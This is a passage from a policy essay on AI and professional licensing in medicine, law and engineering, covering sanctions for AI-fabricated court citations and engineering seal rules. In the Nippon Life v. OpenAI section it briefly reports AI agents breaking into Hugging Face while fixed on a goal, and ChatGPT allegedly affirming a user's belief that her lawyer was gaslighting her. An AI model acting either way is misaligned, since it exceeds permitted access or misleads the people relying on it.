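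States have also acted against chatbots that pose as clinicians. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is behind them, and lets the state's licensing boards enforce the ban. The Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 over whether their chatbots were passing themselves off as mental health services. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

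These actions resemble the Florida case of the man who allegedly used his dead father's engineering seal, because in both the offence is a false claim to a licence. They do much less about the more common situation, in which a chatbot admits to being software and then tells a patient which illness she probably has. In KFF's 2026 poll, 27 percent of adults had used AI for questions about their physical health. In Abbott's terms, doctors are keeping the title in law while losing some of the task in everyday life, and a slogan like the AMA's "don't call it doctor" defends the title.

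State medical boards have to apply all this to individual doctors. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted guidance that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and that they breach their professional duties if they fail to apply human judgment to its output. This is in tension with the AMA's campaign to shield doctors from liability. A civil court that followed the AMA would hold the vendor liable for a defective product, while a board that followed the federation could still discipline the doctor who had relied on it without thinking. This combination might be good, since the patient would get compensation from whoever could afford it and the careless doctor would still risk losing her licence.

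The federation and the AMA held a joint forum on these questions and released a report on it on 12 November. According to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026), the report sets out priorities for modernizing oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The two bodies seem to be cooperating so far, but if the boards took up licensing for AI against the AMA's wishes, that would be a sign that regulators and the profession's lobby no longer agreed.

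### Did payment change the profession's stance?

The order of events doesn't suggest that doctors resisted AI until they could bill for it. The AMA accepted autonomous AI in principle in 2019, provided developers took the liability, two years before the eye exam's billing code took effect. The qualified-human definition came after the 2019 policy, and the June and November 2026 resolutions were even stricter about AI working on its own. Meanwhile, doctors were adopting assistive AI faster than ever. If payment alone had won their consent, the AMA should have softened its position on autonomy over this period. The only clear sign of softening is the October guidance, which coincided with rapid improvement in the models, and that improvement is reason enough for a change of mind.

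Payment has probably had a narrower effect, on which kinds of AI doctors use and defend. They took up note-writing software that needs no billing code, and imaging chains sold AI readings that still involve a radiologist. Autonomous screening, with a fee of about $45, spread slowly. The AMA resists most firmly where a company could treat patients without any doctor being paid, as in Utah. This pattern fits both the self-interest and protective views, as the June resolutions did. The AMA's opposition to insurers using AI to deny claims also fits both, since it protects patients' treatment and doctors' fees.

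Doctors' employment also makes their views on autonomous AI harder to interpret. Most American doctors now work for hospitals or companies, and the fee for an AI test goes to the employer first. A new billing code may leave a hospital radiologist with more scans to read and no benefit. Employed doctors may oppose autonomous reading to protect their jobs, or accept it because they have no choice.

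Better evidence would come from cases where pay changes but the technology doesn't. For example, Medicare could start paying radiologists a supervision fee for normal chest X-rays that software had read alone. If the radiology societies then dropped their safety objections within a year or two, without any new trial, it would be hard to avoid concluding that the money had persuaded them. If they kept objecting even though their members could earn more by agreeing, the case that they object to protect patients would be much stronger.

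A cheaper test would be to describe the same autonomous tool, with the same error rates, to radiologists on fixed salaries at the Department of Veterans Affairs and to radiologists paid per scan, and ask whether they would let it work alone. Doctors who choose salaried jobs may differ in other ways, so studying a practice that switched from one kind of pay to the other would be more informative than comparing employers. The most direct evidence, though, would be the AMA's response to a large trial showing that an autonomous system was safer than doctors at a task they are now paid to do. The AMA's October principle commits it to granting such a system more authority.

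## Law: lawyers' duties, bans on unlicensed practice, and firms that sell AI services

Lawyers face much the same choice about AI as doctors, but their mistakes are easier to catch. Most court filings are public, opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for errors in them, and judges can impose penalties. So if professionals reliably check AI's work anywhere, it is probably in litigation.

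### What lawyers owe their clients

In Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) set out lawyers' duties when they use generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and regulators in several states, including California, Florida and New York, have issued their own guidance, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*.

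The committee applied existing rules to the new tools. To be competent, a lawyer must reasonably understand what a tool can do and where it fails, and must check its output. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the committee as saying that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task". Managing lawyers must set clear policies and make sure staff follow them. A lawyer also needs the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, because that information might resurface in an answer to somebody else. The committee thought a standard sentence in the engagement letter would not be enough.

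The committee was stricter about fees than the AMA has been with doctors. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she spends, including time instructing the software and reviewing its draft. If a motion that used to take five hours at $400 an hour now takes 15 minutes of prompting and an hour of review, the bill falls from $2,000 to $500. The committee added that even a flat fee may be unreasonable if it stays the same after AI has made the work much faster.

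A lawyer who followed this advice would earn less from each task, which doesn't fit the self-interest view well. The advice also has a drawback for clients. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises the committee for accepting AI but argues that the opinion "misfires" on fees, partly because a lawyer who must pass on all the savings has little reason to buy the software or learn to use it. The Virginia State Bar's later Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 is more lenient. It treats time as only one factor in a reasonable fee and doesn't require lawyers to charge less merely because AI made them faster. Both bodies hold lawyers responsible for the work, but they disagree on who should get the money AI saves.

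One benefit of hourly billing is that lawyers get paid for checking citations. Reading 60 cited cases at ten minutes each takes ten hours, and an hourly client pays for all that time. A lawyer who charges a flat fee or takes a share of the winnings earns nothing extra for the same work. In an analysis for Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, Riana Pfefferkorn found that invented citations usually came from the plaintiff's side, and plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings. Her figures don't show that fee arrangements caused the errors, but if flat fees replace hourly bills, more lawyers will have a financial reason to skip the checks.

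### How courts punish invented citations

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit over a passenger's knee injury, Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, Mata's lawyers supplied the text of some of them, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined them $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

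Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court. Judges have since tended to punish dishonesty more heavily than carelessness. A Colorado lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, with most of it stayed, after he blamed a legal intern for his own failure to check. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined another lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and made a similar comment, according to Vaquill. This approach encourages lawyers to admit their mistakes, but it also means that a lawyer who never checks may receive a fairly light penalty by apologizing promptly.

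The harshest result so far fell on a client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, a lawyer kept filing invented citations after the judge had warned him, including one in his explanation of the earlier ones. Of the 60 cases cited in one brief, 14 didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Katherine Failla entered default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. She later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Enforcing a duty meant to protect clients harmed one here, though a default judgment at least gives companies a reason to ask how their lawyers check their work.

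Using AI to check AI output is apparently a common mistake. A law clerk warned a Louisiana lawyer that a draft contained fabricated quotations, and the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course, writing, "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

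England's High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025). In the first, a homelessness claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. Dame Victoria Sharp, who led the court, warned that penalties could range from public admonition to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also said that guidance alone hadn't been enough, and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms had to take practical steps. That puts some responsibility on the people who set workloads, whom the nominal-responsibility view would also blame.

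### Have sanctions slowed the problem?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many of the people in these cases aren't lawyers. When Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list that includes suspected cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he attributes 64 percent of the entries to people representing themselves and 18 percent to lawyers or their firms.

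Most American lawyers in Charlotin's database received no professional discipline. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest, in an Oregon case, was about $110,000 in penalties and costs. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis that found that courts' responses to similar errors ranged from a warning to a suspension.

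The publicity around *Mata* didn't deter many people. The programmer Simon Willison had expected the story to keep lawyers from repeating the mistake, but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Elite firms made the mistake too. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's oldest firms, apologized to a judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of them clerical, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report.

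The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. These figures are provisional because he adds older decisions as he finds them. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, so at least 33 of the new entries date from before the fourth quarter. Still, the drop of nearly a fifth between the first and third quarters is hard to explain by late entries alone, and it happened while more lawyers were using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students whom firms hire for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

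Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Penalties also rose over the same period, and the totals can't show how much each contributed, but comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves might. Judges can suspend a lawyer, whereas most of the self-represented people in Charlotin's list from late April 2026 received only a warning. If sanctions caused the decline, lawyers' cases should have fallen faster, while better models would have helped both groups. Anyone could check this, because the database records the date and type of party for each case.

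If models stop inventing cases but go on misreading real ones, the database could shrink even if lawyers rely on AI as uncritically as before. A judge's clerk can discover in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that a brief has misdescribed it. Of 3,609 errors in the analysis that Legal Reader relays, 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent misdescribed real cases, and 20 percent were false quotations.

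Some courts require filers to vouch for their citations in advance. One state's revised court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), make filers verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Other courts make lawyers label work they produced with AI. The journalist Joe Patrice, a former lawyer, expects these labels to become useless once all the software lawyers use includes AI, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A rule about citations is better because it applies whichever tool the lawyer used, though a lawyer can still sign a certificate without reading the cases.

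### Bans on unlicensed practice meet software

A lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing has broken a duty that comes with her licence. Software has no law licence, so when a company sells legal help directly to the public, the profession can act against it by invoking the ban on unauthorized practice. American courts have traditionally allowed anyone to publish general information about law but reserved advice on a particular person's problem for lawyers. Software blurs this line because it can be sold to the general public, as a book is, and still respond to one person's problem.

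In an early dispute in Texas, a lawyers' committee sued over Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, and in 1999 a federal judge barred its sale as unauthorized practice. The legislature promptly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer, and the appeals court vacated the injunction. The committee's defeat in the legislature resembled that of North Carolina's medical board, which later lost some of its power over doctors at executions.

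LegalZoom, which uses customers' answers to an online questionnaire to prepare wills and business documents, faced similar challenges. In a Missouri class action, a federal judge ruled in 2011 that the company could be doing more than selling blank forms, because its software and staff completed the document for the customer, and the company settled. In 2015 LegalZoom ended a long dispute with North Carolina's bar by agreeing, among other things, to have a local lawyer review its templates. The review protected customers from templates that misstated state law, but the agreement didn't require anyone to check whether a customer had picked the right document.

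DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have an AI whisper arguments to a defendant in traffic court in 2023, but dropped the idea after, he said, state bar officials threatened him with prosecution. An Illinois law firm sued the company, but a judge dismissed the case because the firm hadn't shown that it had suffered any harm. The Federal Trade Commission then used ordinary consumer-protection law, alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 in an order that became final in 2025. The commission's approach has an advantage over a ban on unlicensed practice, since a company with good evidence of quality has a defence.

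*Upsolve v. James* tested whether bans on unlicensed practice violate free speech. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts, mostly on how to fill in a simple court form. Many debtors never respond and lose by default. In 2022 a federal judge blocked the state from prosecuting the volunteers, but in 2025 the Second Circuit vacated his order. It sent the case back, holding that the judge had applied too strict a test because the state's rules didn't depend on the content of the advice. The case involved human volunteers, but if a state can defend its rules under the less strict test against free advice from trained people, it should find them easier to defend against a chatbot.

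The main suit against an AI developer is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which the insurer filed in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and when her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it, she allegedly asked ChatGPT whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it said he had. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that she dismissed her lawyers and filed more than 60 documents that the insurer says ChatGPT wrote. Nippon wants $10.3 million in damages and an end to ChatGPT's legal services. *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (The Japan News, 2026) notes that in October 2025 OpenAI barred users from seeking tailored legal advice, but the ban came too late for this dispute and ChatGPT could still give such advice.

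In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, 2026) and that people who misuse the tool are responsible for what they file. Nippon replied that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools. It also cited OpenAI's description of the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on their goal, to argue that OpenAI attributes intentions to its models when that suits it. As of October, the case was still pending.

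Nippon's unauthorized-practice claim against OpenAI may not get a clear answer. Kalish writes that an unlicensed friend who had advised Dela Torre in this way would have broken Illinois law, although she was free to write her own filings. A 1917 Illinois law forbids corporations to provide legal services and seems to fit OpenAI, but Nippon relied on an older statute aimed at unlicensed individuals. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore mean only that Nippon chose the wrong statute. Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff because it was never ChatGPT's client. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said that the limits on who may represent a client existed to protect the client from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon objects instead to the cost of answering someone who could suddenly afford to keep suing.

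### Lawyers with a stake in AI

Law firms are also investing in AI. In April 2025 the international firm A&O Shearman announced that it would build AI agents with Harvey, a legal software company, for tasks such as reviewing loans and working out where a merger needs antitrust filings. The firm is to receive a share of the revenue when Harvey sells the agents to others. Cleary Gottlieb, another large firm, bought the AI company Springbok the same year.

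American rules let a law firm own a software company but mostly forbid a software company from owning a law firm. The ABA's Model Rule 5.4 bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers or practising in a firm that non-lawyers partly own. The justification is that outside investors would press lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. This worry is reasonable, and Starr's history of corporate medicine supports it. But a firm that earns money every time its AI agent runs also has a financial reason to think the agent is good enough, and Rule 5.4 doesn't cover that incentive. The general rules on conflicts of interest might protect the client, if the client found out about it.

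Arizona abolished its version of the rule in 2021 and now licenses firms with non-lawyer owners, called alternative business structures. LegalZoom, which lawyers had accused of unlicensed practice, obtained a licence the same year, allowing it to employ lawyers and sell their advice there. In 2025 Eudia, an AI company, opened an Arizona firm on the same basis. But the ABA's House of Delegates reaffirmed its opposition to non-lawyer ownership in 2022, and California passed a law in 2025 that restricts its lawyers from sharing contingency fees with such firms.

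England has allowed outside ownership of law firms for over a decade, and in May 2025 its Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to recover small debts. Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder letter and can take a claim of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. It must get the client's approval before each step, it doesn't let the model propose case law, and named solicitors answer to the regulator for everything it sends out. It also carries the insurance required of any English law firm. These conditions are sensible, and the ban on proposing case law directly addresses the kind of error recorded in Charlotin's database. Many small traders would otherwise write off an unpaid £300 invoice, so Garfield's cheap letters mostly don't take work away from anyone.

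The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone further and uses AI to help decide disputes. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system summarizes the claims, weighs the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. The parties must agree to use it. The AAA developed the system with the consultancy McKinsey and says that it drew on past construction awards and on arbitrators' reasoning. The AAA could help show whether the human review is substantive by publishing data such as how long arbitrators spend on each file and how often they change the outcome. If they almost never change it, either the drafts are excellent or the review is nominal, and the AAA would need to test arbitrators with deliberately flawed drafts to find out which.

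Arbitrators elsewhere have had less success with AI. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on authorities that didn't exist, according to Charlotin's database.

### Judges who sign the machine's draft

Judges punish lawyers for AI errors, and some have made the same errors. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained made-up material. Both later told Senator Chuck Grassley that staff had used AI and that the rulings had not gone through the usual review, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

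Wingate's ruling had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. He blamed a "lapse in human oversight", explaining that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to draft the order and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) reports that a second clerk now reviews every draft and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. These checks are better than most of the courses that judges order lawyers to take. But Wingate attributed the mistake largely to a clerk and a filing system, an explanation judges don't usually accept from lawyers.

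The Fifth Circuit didn't accept it either. In October 2026 it overturned a later injunction in the same case and sent the case to a different judge. The panel wrote that an objective observer might question the proceedings' impartiality, and suggested that it was "being charitable" to blame an AI agent for ignoring the law, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The panel also thought the injunction was legally wrong, so AI wasn't the only problem. Still, losing the case is a real penalty for a judge who has life tenure and can be removed only by Congress.

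Other courts have had similar trouble. An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT to research an order that contained two invented citations (Dechert). In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI. Judges have long signed drafts that clerks wrote, and sometimes orders that the winning side proposed. Signing them without reading every cited case was already risky, and AI increases the risk.

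Official guidance leaves the responsibility with the judge. England's guidance for judges, first issued in 2023 and revised several times since, says they are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name and advises against using AI for legal analysis. Interim guidance for the American federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns against delegating to AI core judicial functions such as deciding cases.

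Recital 61, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, accepts that AI can support judges but states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law and aren't binding by themselves. The Act's binding text classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts or law, or apply the law to a case, and it treats similar tools in arbitration and mediation the same way. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and courts that use them must assign oversight to competent people. Neither the recital nor these duties set a minimum amount of time or thought for the human decision, so a judge who approved AI drafts very quickly might still comply.

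### Does a lawyer's licence change the answer?

Lawyers seem to treat AI differently when a licensed firm sells it. The ABA lets lawyers use AI and bill for it, while bar officials challenged LegalZoom and reportedly threatened DoNotPay. LegalZoom became acceptable in Arizona once it had a licence and its own lawyers. Garfield might have had more difficulty in most American states, where a company that isn't a law firm can't sell legal advice.

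There are good reasons for some of this. A licensed firm must protect confidences, avoid conflicts of interest and, in England, carry insurance, and a regulator can close it. Chatbot users generally have none of these protections. Judges have also sanctioned lawyers whose errors came from CoCounsel and Lexis, research tools sold to lawyers, which is evidence against the idea that lawyers simply protect their own. The Sixth Circuit warned in 2026 that errors remain a risk even when trusted providers sponsor the tool (Vaquill). A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues supports that warning, finding that leading legal research tools gave false or misleading answers in 17 to 33 percent of tests (UNC Law Library).

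The ban on outside ownership of law firms is harder to defend as a response to AI, because it concerns who gets the profits. If investors make lawyers careless, the effect should be visible in Arizona, which allows outside owners. The state could compare complaints, malpractice claims and sanctions per thousand clients at firms with outside owners and at ordinary firms that do the same kind of work. If the outside-owned firms did no worse over several years, lawyers elsewhere would have little reason to support the ban except to protect their income.

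A more direct test would let an AI company that isn't a law firm operate on the same terms as Garfield: insurance, a named person answerable to a regulator, client approval at each step and no AI-generated case law. A state could start with debt defence, where most people have no lawyer, and randomly assign applicants to the software, to trained volunteers like Upsolve's, or to the usual court leaflet. The outcomes would be easy to count, since a defendant either answers the claim or loses by default. If the software did well and bar associations dropped their objections, that would suggest they had been worried about accountability. If they still objected to a tool that met every condition they impose on a licensed firm, they would more likely be protecting lawyers' income.

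## Engineering: the engineer's seal and the engineers who need none

A lawyer may let any person or program draft a brief, as long as she checks it before filing. American engineers work under a stricter rule. They are supposed to control a design while it takes shape, and a careful check at the end isn't enough. Engineers vouch for that control with a seal, a stamp bearing their name and licence number. Building departments generally won't issue a permit for a large structure without sealed plans, so an engineer who withholds the seal can hold up construction.

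### What a seal certifies

NCEES, the council that sets the engineering licensing exams, drafts a Model Law for states to adopt. Under that law, an engineer is in responsible charge only if she controls the work directly and supervises it herself. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) uses this definition in its position statement *Responsible Charge* (2017) and adds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion. NSPE does not count reviewing finished drawings as responsible charge if the engineer was not involved in the design.

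States write their own rules. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer must have made the technical decisions in a design and takes legal responsibility for the work. An Alabama engineer who signs a seal also certifies competence in the subject, according to a survey of state rules by the law firm Baker Donelson. The seal therefore certifies that a competent person controlled the work and takes responsibility for it, not that the design is free of errors.

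Taken literally, the Alabama rule hardly allows a program to pick the size of a beam, unless the engineer then makes the decision again herself. North Carolina's rule may be easier to meet. The state's licensing board, NCBELS (2024), removed the word "employee" from it, which allows work by outside contractors and perhaps by software. But the engineer must still have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it.

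Only some documents need a seal. But CSI (2024), an institute for people who write construction specifications, points out that state laws require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of all work that counts as practising the profession, at any stage of a project. Even a preliminary layout that never reaches a permit office needs an engineer in control of it.

### Plan stamping

An engineer who seals work he didn't control is plan stamping. A typical case would be a builder who draws his own plans and pays an engineer a few hundred dollars to stamp them. Engineers had a name and a penalty for this kind of nominal review long before AI. Boards can reprimand, fine or suspend a plan stamper, or revoke his licence. Improper use of the seal was among the most common violations in Texas disciplinary cases from 2024 and 2025, according to *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, a summary by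 PDH-Pro, a company that sells training to engineers.

The heaviest penalties tend to follow a disaster. In 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on the upper connections. The engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating the effect. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan. They argued that the profession customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but a state appeals court upheld the penalties in 1988.

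Plan stamping is hard to catch unless something collapses. Sealed plans don't show how long the engineer spent on them, and a weak beam may hold for years until a heavy snow. To find out how common the practice is, a board could send plans with a deliberate error to engineers who advertise quick sealing and count how many come back stamped.

Some offenders forge a seal without involving an engineer. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects says in *Individual License Numbers Removed from Licensee Lookup* that it took licence numbers off its website because people were using them to forge seals, particularly through online freelance marketplaces. Clients who want to verify a number now have to contact the board. NCEES (2026) has set up a working group on fraudulent seals.

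### Sleipner A and the check by hand

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes advisory opinions on hypothetical cases, decided about 35 years ago that an engineer may seal documents made with computer-aided drafting, as long as she or engineers under her direction prepared them. The board worried that engineers would use such programs as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". In a later case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting even someone who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. He then offered design services in a field where he had no experience, and the board found this unethical. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* recounts both decisions.

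The board's worry was reasonable. In August 1991 a crew was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord for a test when the wall of a hollow cell gave way. The crew escaped, but the base sank and broke up, at a cost usually put at around $700 million. Its designers had used a finite element program, which divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces in each. They had divided the cell walls too crudely, so the program underestimated the shear, the force that makes one part of a wall slide past the next, by about 47 percent. The walls had to resist nearly twice the shear they were designed for. The steel reinforcement at the weakest point was also too short.

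A simple calculation can expose an error of that size. Water pushes on the whole width of a wall, and each end carries about half the load. Under 65 metres of water the pressure is roughly 650 kilonewtons per square metre. On a strip of wall one metre high and, say, four metres wide, this comes to 2,600 kilonewtons, or 1,300 at each end. If the computer model gives a figure closer to 700, something is wrong with the model. More careful calculations after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of about 62 metres, and it had failed at about 65.

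The engineers who designed the replacement went back to the hand methods of the 1970s instead of waiting for a new computer analysis. In a 1997 study of the failure, Michael Collins and his colleagues report that most of the new base had been built by the time the computer results arrived. The profession kept using finite element programs, which are now universal, but concluded that an engineer should check a program's output by an independent and simpler method, especially where a failure would be catastrophic.

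Sleipner A is evidence that human interpretation is not enough to make a tool safe. The program was assistive by the definition used for AI, because engineers interpreted its results before anyone poured concrete. Those engineers were competent, but they trusted a wrong number. The case is also encouraging, because the check that would have helped takes much less time than the analysis it tests. If AI designs can be checked as quickly, an engineer could take responsibility for far more work and still review it properly.

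### An AI draft and a cursory review

NSPE's ethics board took up AI in case 24-2. Its fictional Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer who lacks confidence in his writing. His mentor, who used to review his drafts, has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the site's water infrastructure. Engineer A has AI software draft both. He checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

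The board concluded that using AI for the plans wasn't unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. It compared AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets the limits of a problem and challenges the answer. It judged the report partly ethical because Engineer A had kept it under his direction and control, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.

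The two rulings are hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition. Engineer A gave the software his material and a few prompts, then did most of his work on the report after it had produced a draft. If thorough checking afterwards can count as control, the ban on after-the-fact review is less strict than it looks. That is probably the only workable reading, since otherwise an engineer could hardly use a program that produces a complete draft. But it brings the engineers' rule close to the lawyers', and compliance then depends on how good the checking is.

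The errors in the plans show why this is difficult. An engineer can find a misaligned dimension by adding up the numbers, but can find a missing safety feature only by knowing that it should be there. The client in the case knew, but many clients wouldn't.

The board decided that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it recommended telling clients when AI plays a significant part. It didn't discuss fees, but an engineer on a fixed fee, unlike a lawyer who bills by the hour, keeps the money AI saves. Plan stamping was always profitable for that reason, and AI gives the same incentive to engineers who would never have stamped a stranger's drawings.

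### What engineering societies and boards require

In *Policy Statement 573* (July 2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) declares that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace the judgment of a licensed engineer. Pasquale's defenders also rely on the accountability argument, but the claim about judgment could become outdated. The statement gives no method for checking a design. ASCE (2025) warned that relying too much on AI may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence.

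The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, responding to what it called numerous inquiries, treats AI as a tool like any other in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). Engineers must review AI output, are responsible for whatever they seal, and shouldn't use AI on projects where they lack established competence. The board judged its existing rules adequate. In August 2025, NCEES's member boards adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI, according to NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025).

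These bodies agree that a human must review AI's work, but they leave the method to the engineer. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026) notes that architects are in the same position. Insurers are already asking design firms how they use AI and manage its risks. An insurer that charged more to firms without independent checks might influence engineers sooner than a licensing board would.

The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4731* (2026), introduced in March, would require licensing boards to adopt policies on generative AI. The director of the state's Division of Consumer Affairs would write a model policy for all the licensed occupations the division regulates, from medicine to engineering, and each board would adopt it with whatever changes its occupation needs. The amended bill would give the director six months and the boards nine, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed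 New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The first rules would skip the usual public comment process and expire within a year unless the regulators readopted them in the normal way.

ATA Action (2026), a telehealth lobby, supports the bill's aim but objects to the haste. Mondaq's *One AI Policy, Dozens Of Professions* reports that by the autumn two Assembly committees had approved the bill but neither chamber had passed it. The article also notes that the bill doesn't define a violation or set a penalty, so two boards might treat the same conduct differently.

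For engineers, the definition of AI is a bigger problem. The bill covers systems "designed to simulate human communication" in text, audio or images. That clearly includes a chatbot that drafts an engineer's report, but it may not include a program that calculates the thickness of a wall, even though a mistake in that program is more likely to kill someone. The state's engineering board could cover such programs when it adapts the policy, for example by listing the calculations that an engineer must repeat by an independent method. If the board only replaced the word "licensee" with "engineer", the policy would add little to the Texas opinion.

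### Engineers without a seal

All of this applies to the minority of engineers who need a licence. Only about one in five Americans in architecture and engineering jobs holds one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most states let people who work for a manufacturer design its products without a licence, a rule known as the industrial exemption, so the people who design cars, aircraft and phones mostly don't need one. Many states also exempt utilities. The usual justification for the industrial exemption is that the company answers for its products, through product liability and through regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

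Like software developers, unlicensed engineers have no licence to lose and less power to refuse work than licensed engineers. NCEES (2025) urges everyone who practises engineering to get a licence, even if they are exempt from the requirement, and NSPE also opposes the exemptions where public safety is at stake. Both organisations would benefit from more licensing, NCEES through exam fees and NSPE through a larger pool of potential members.

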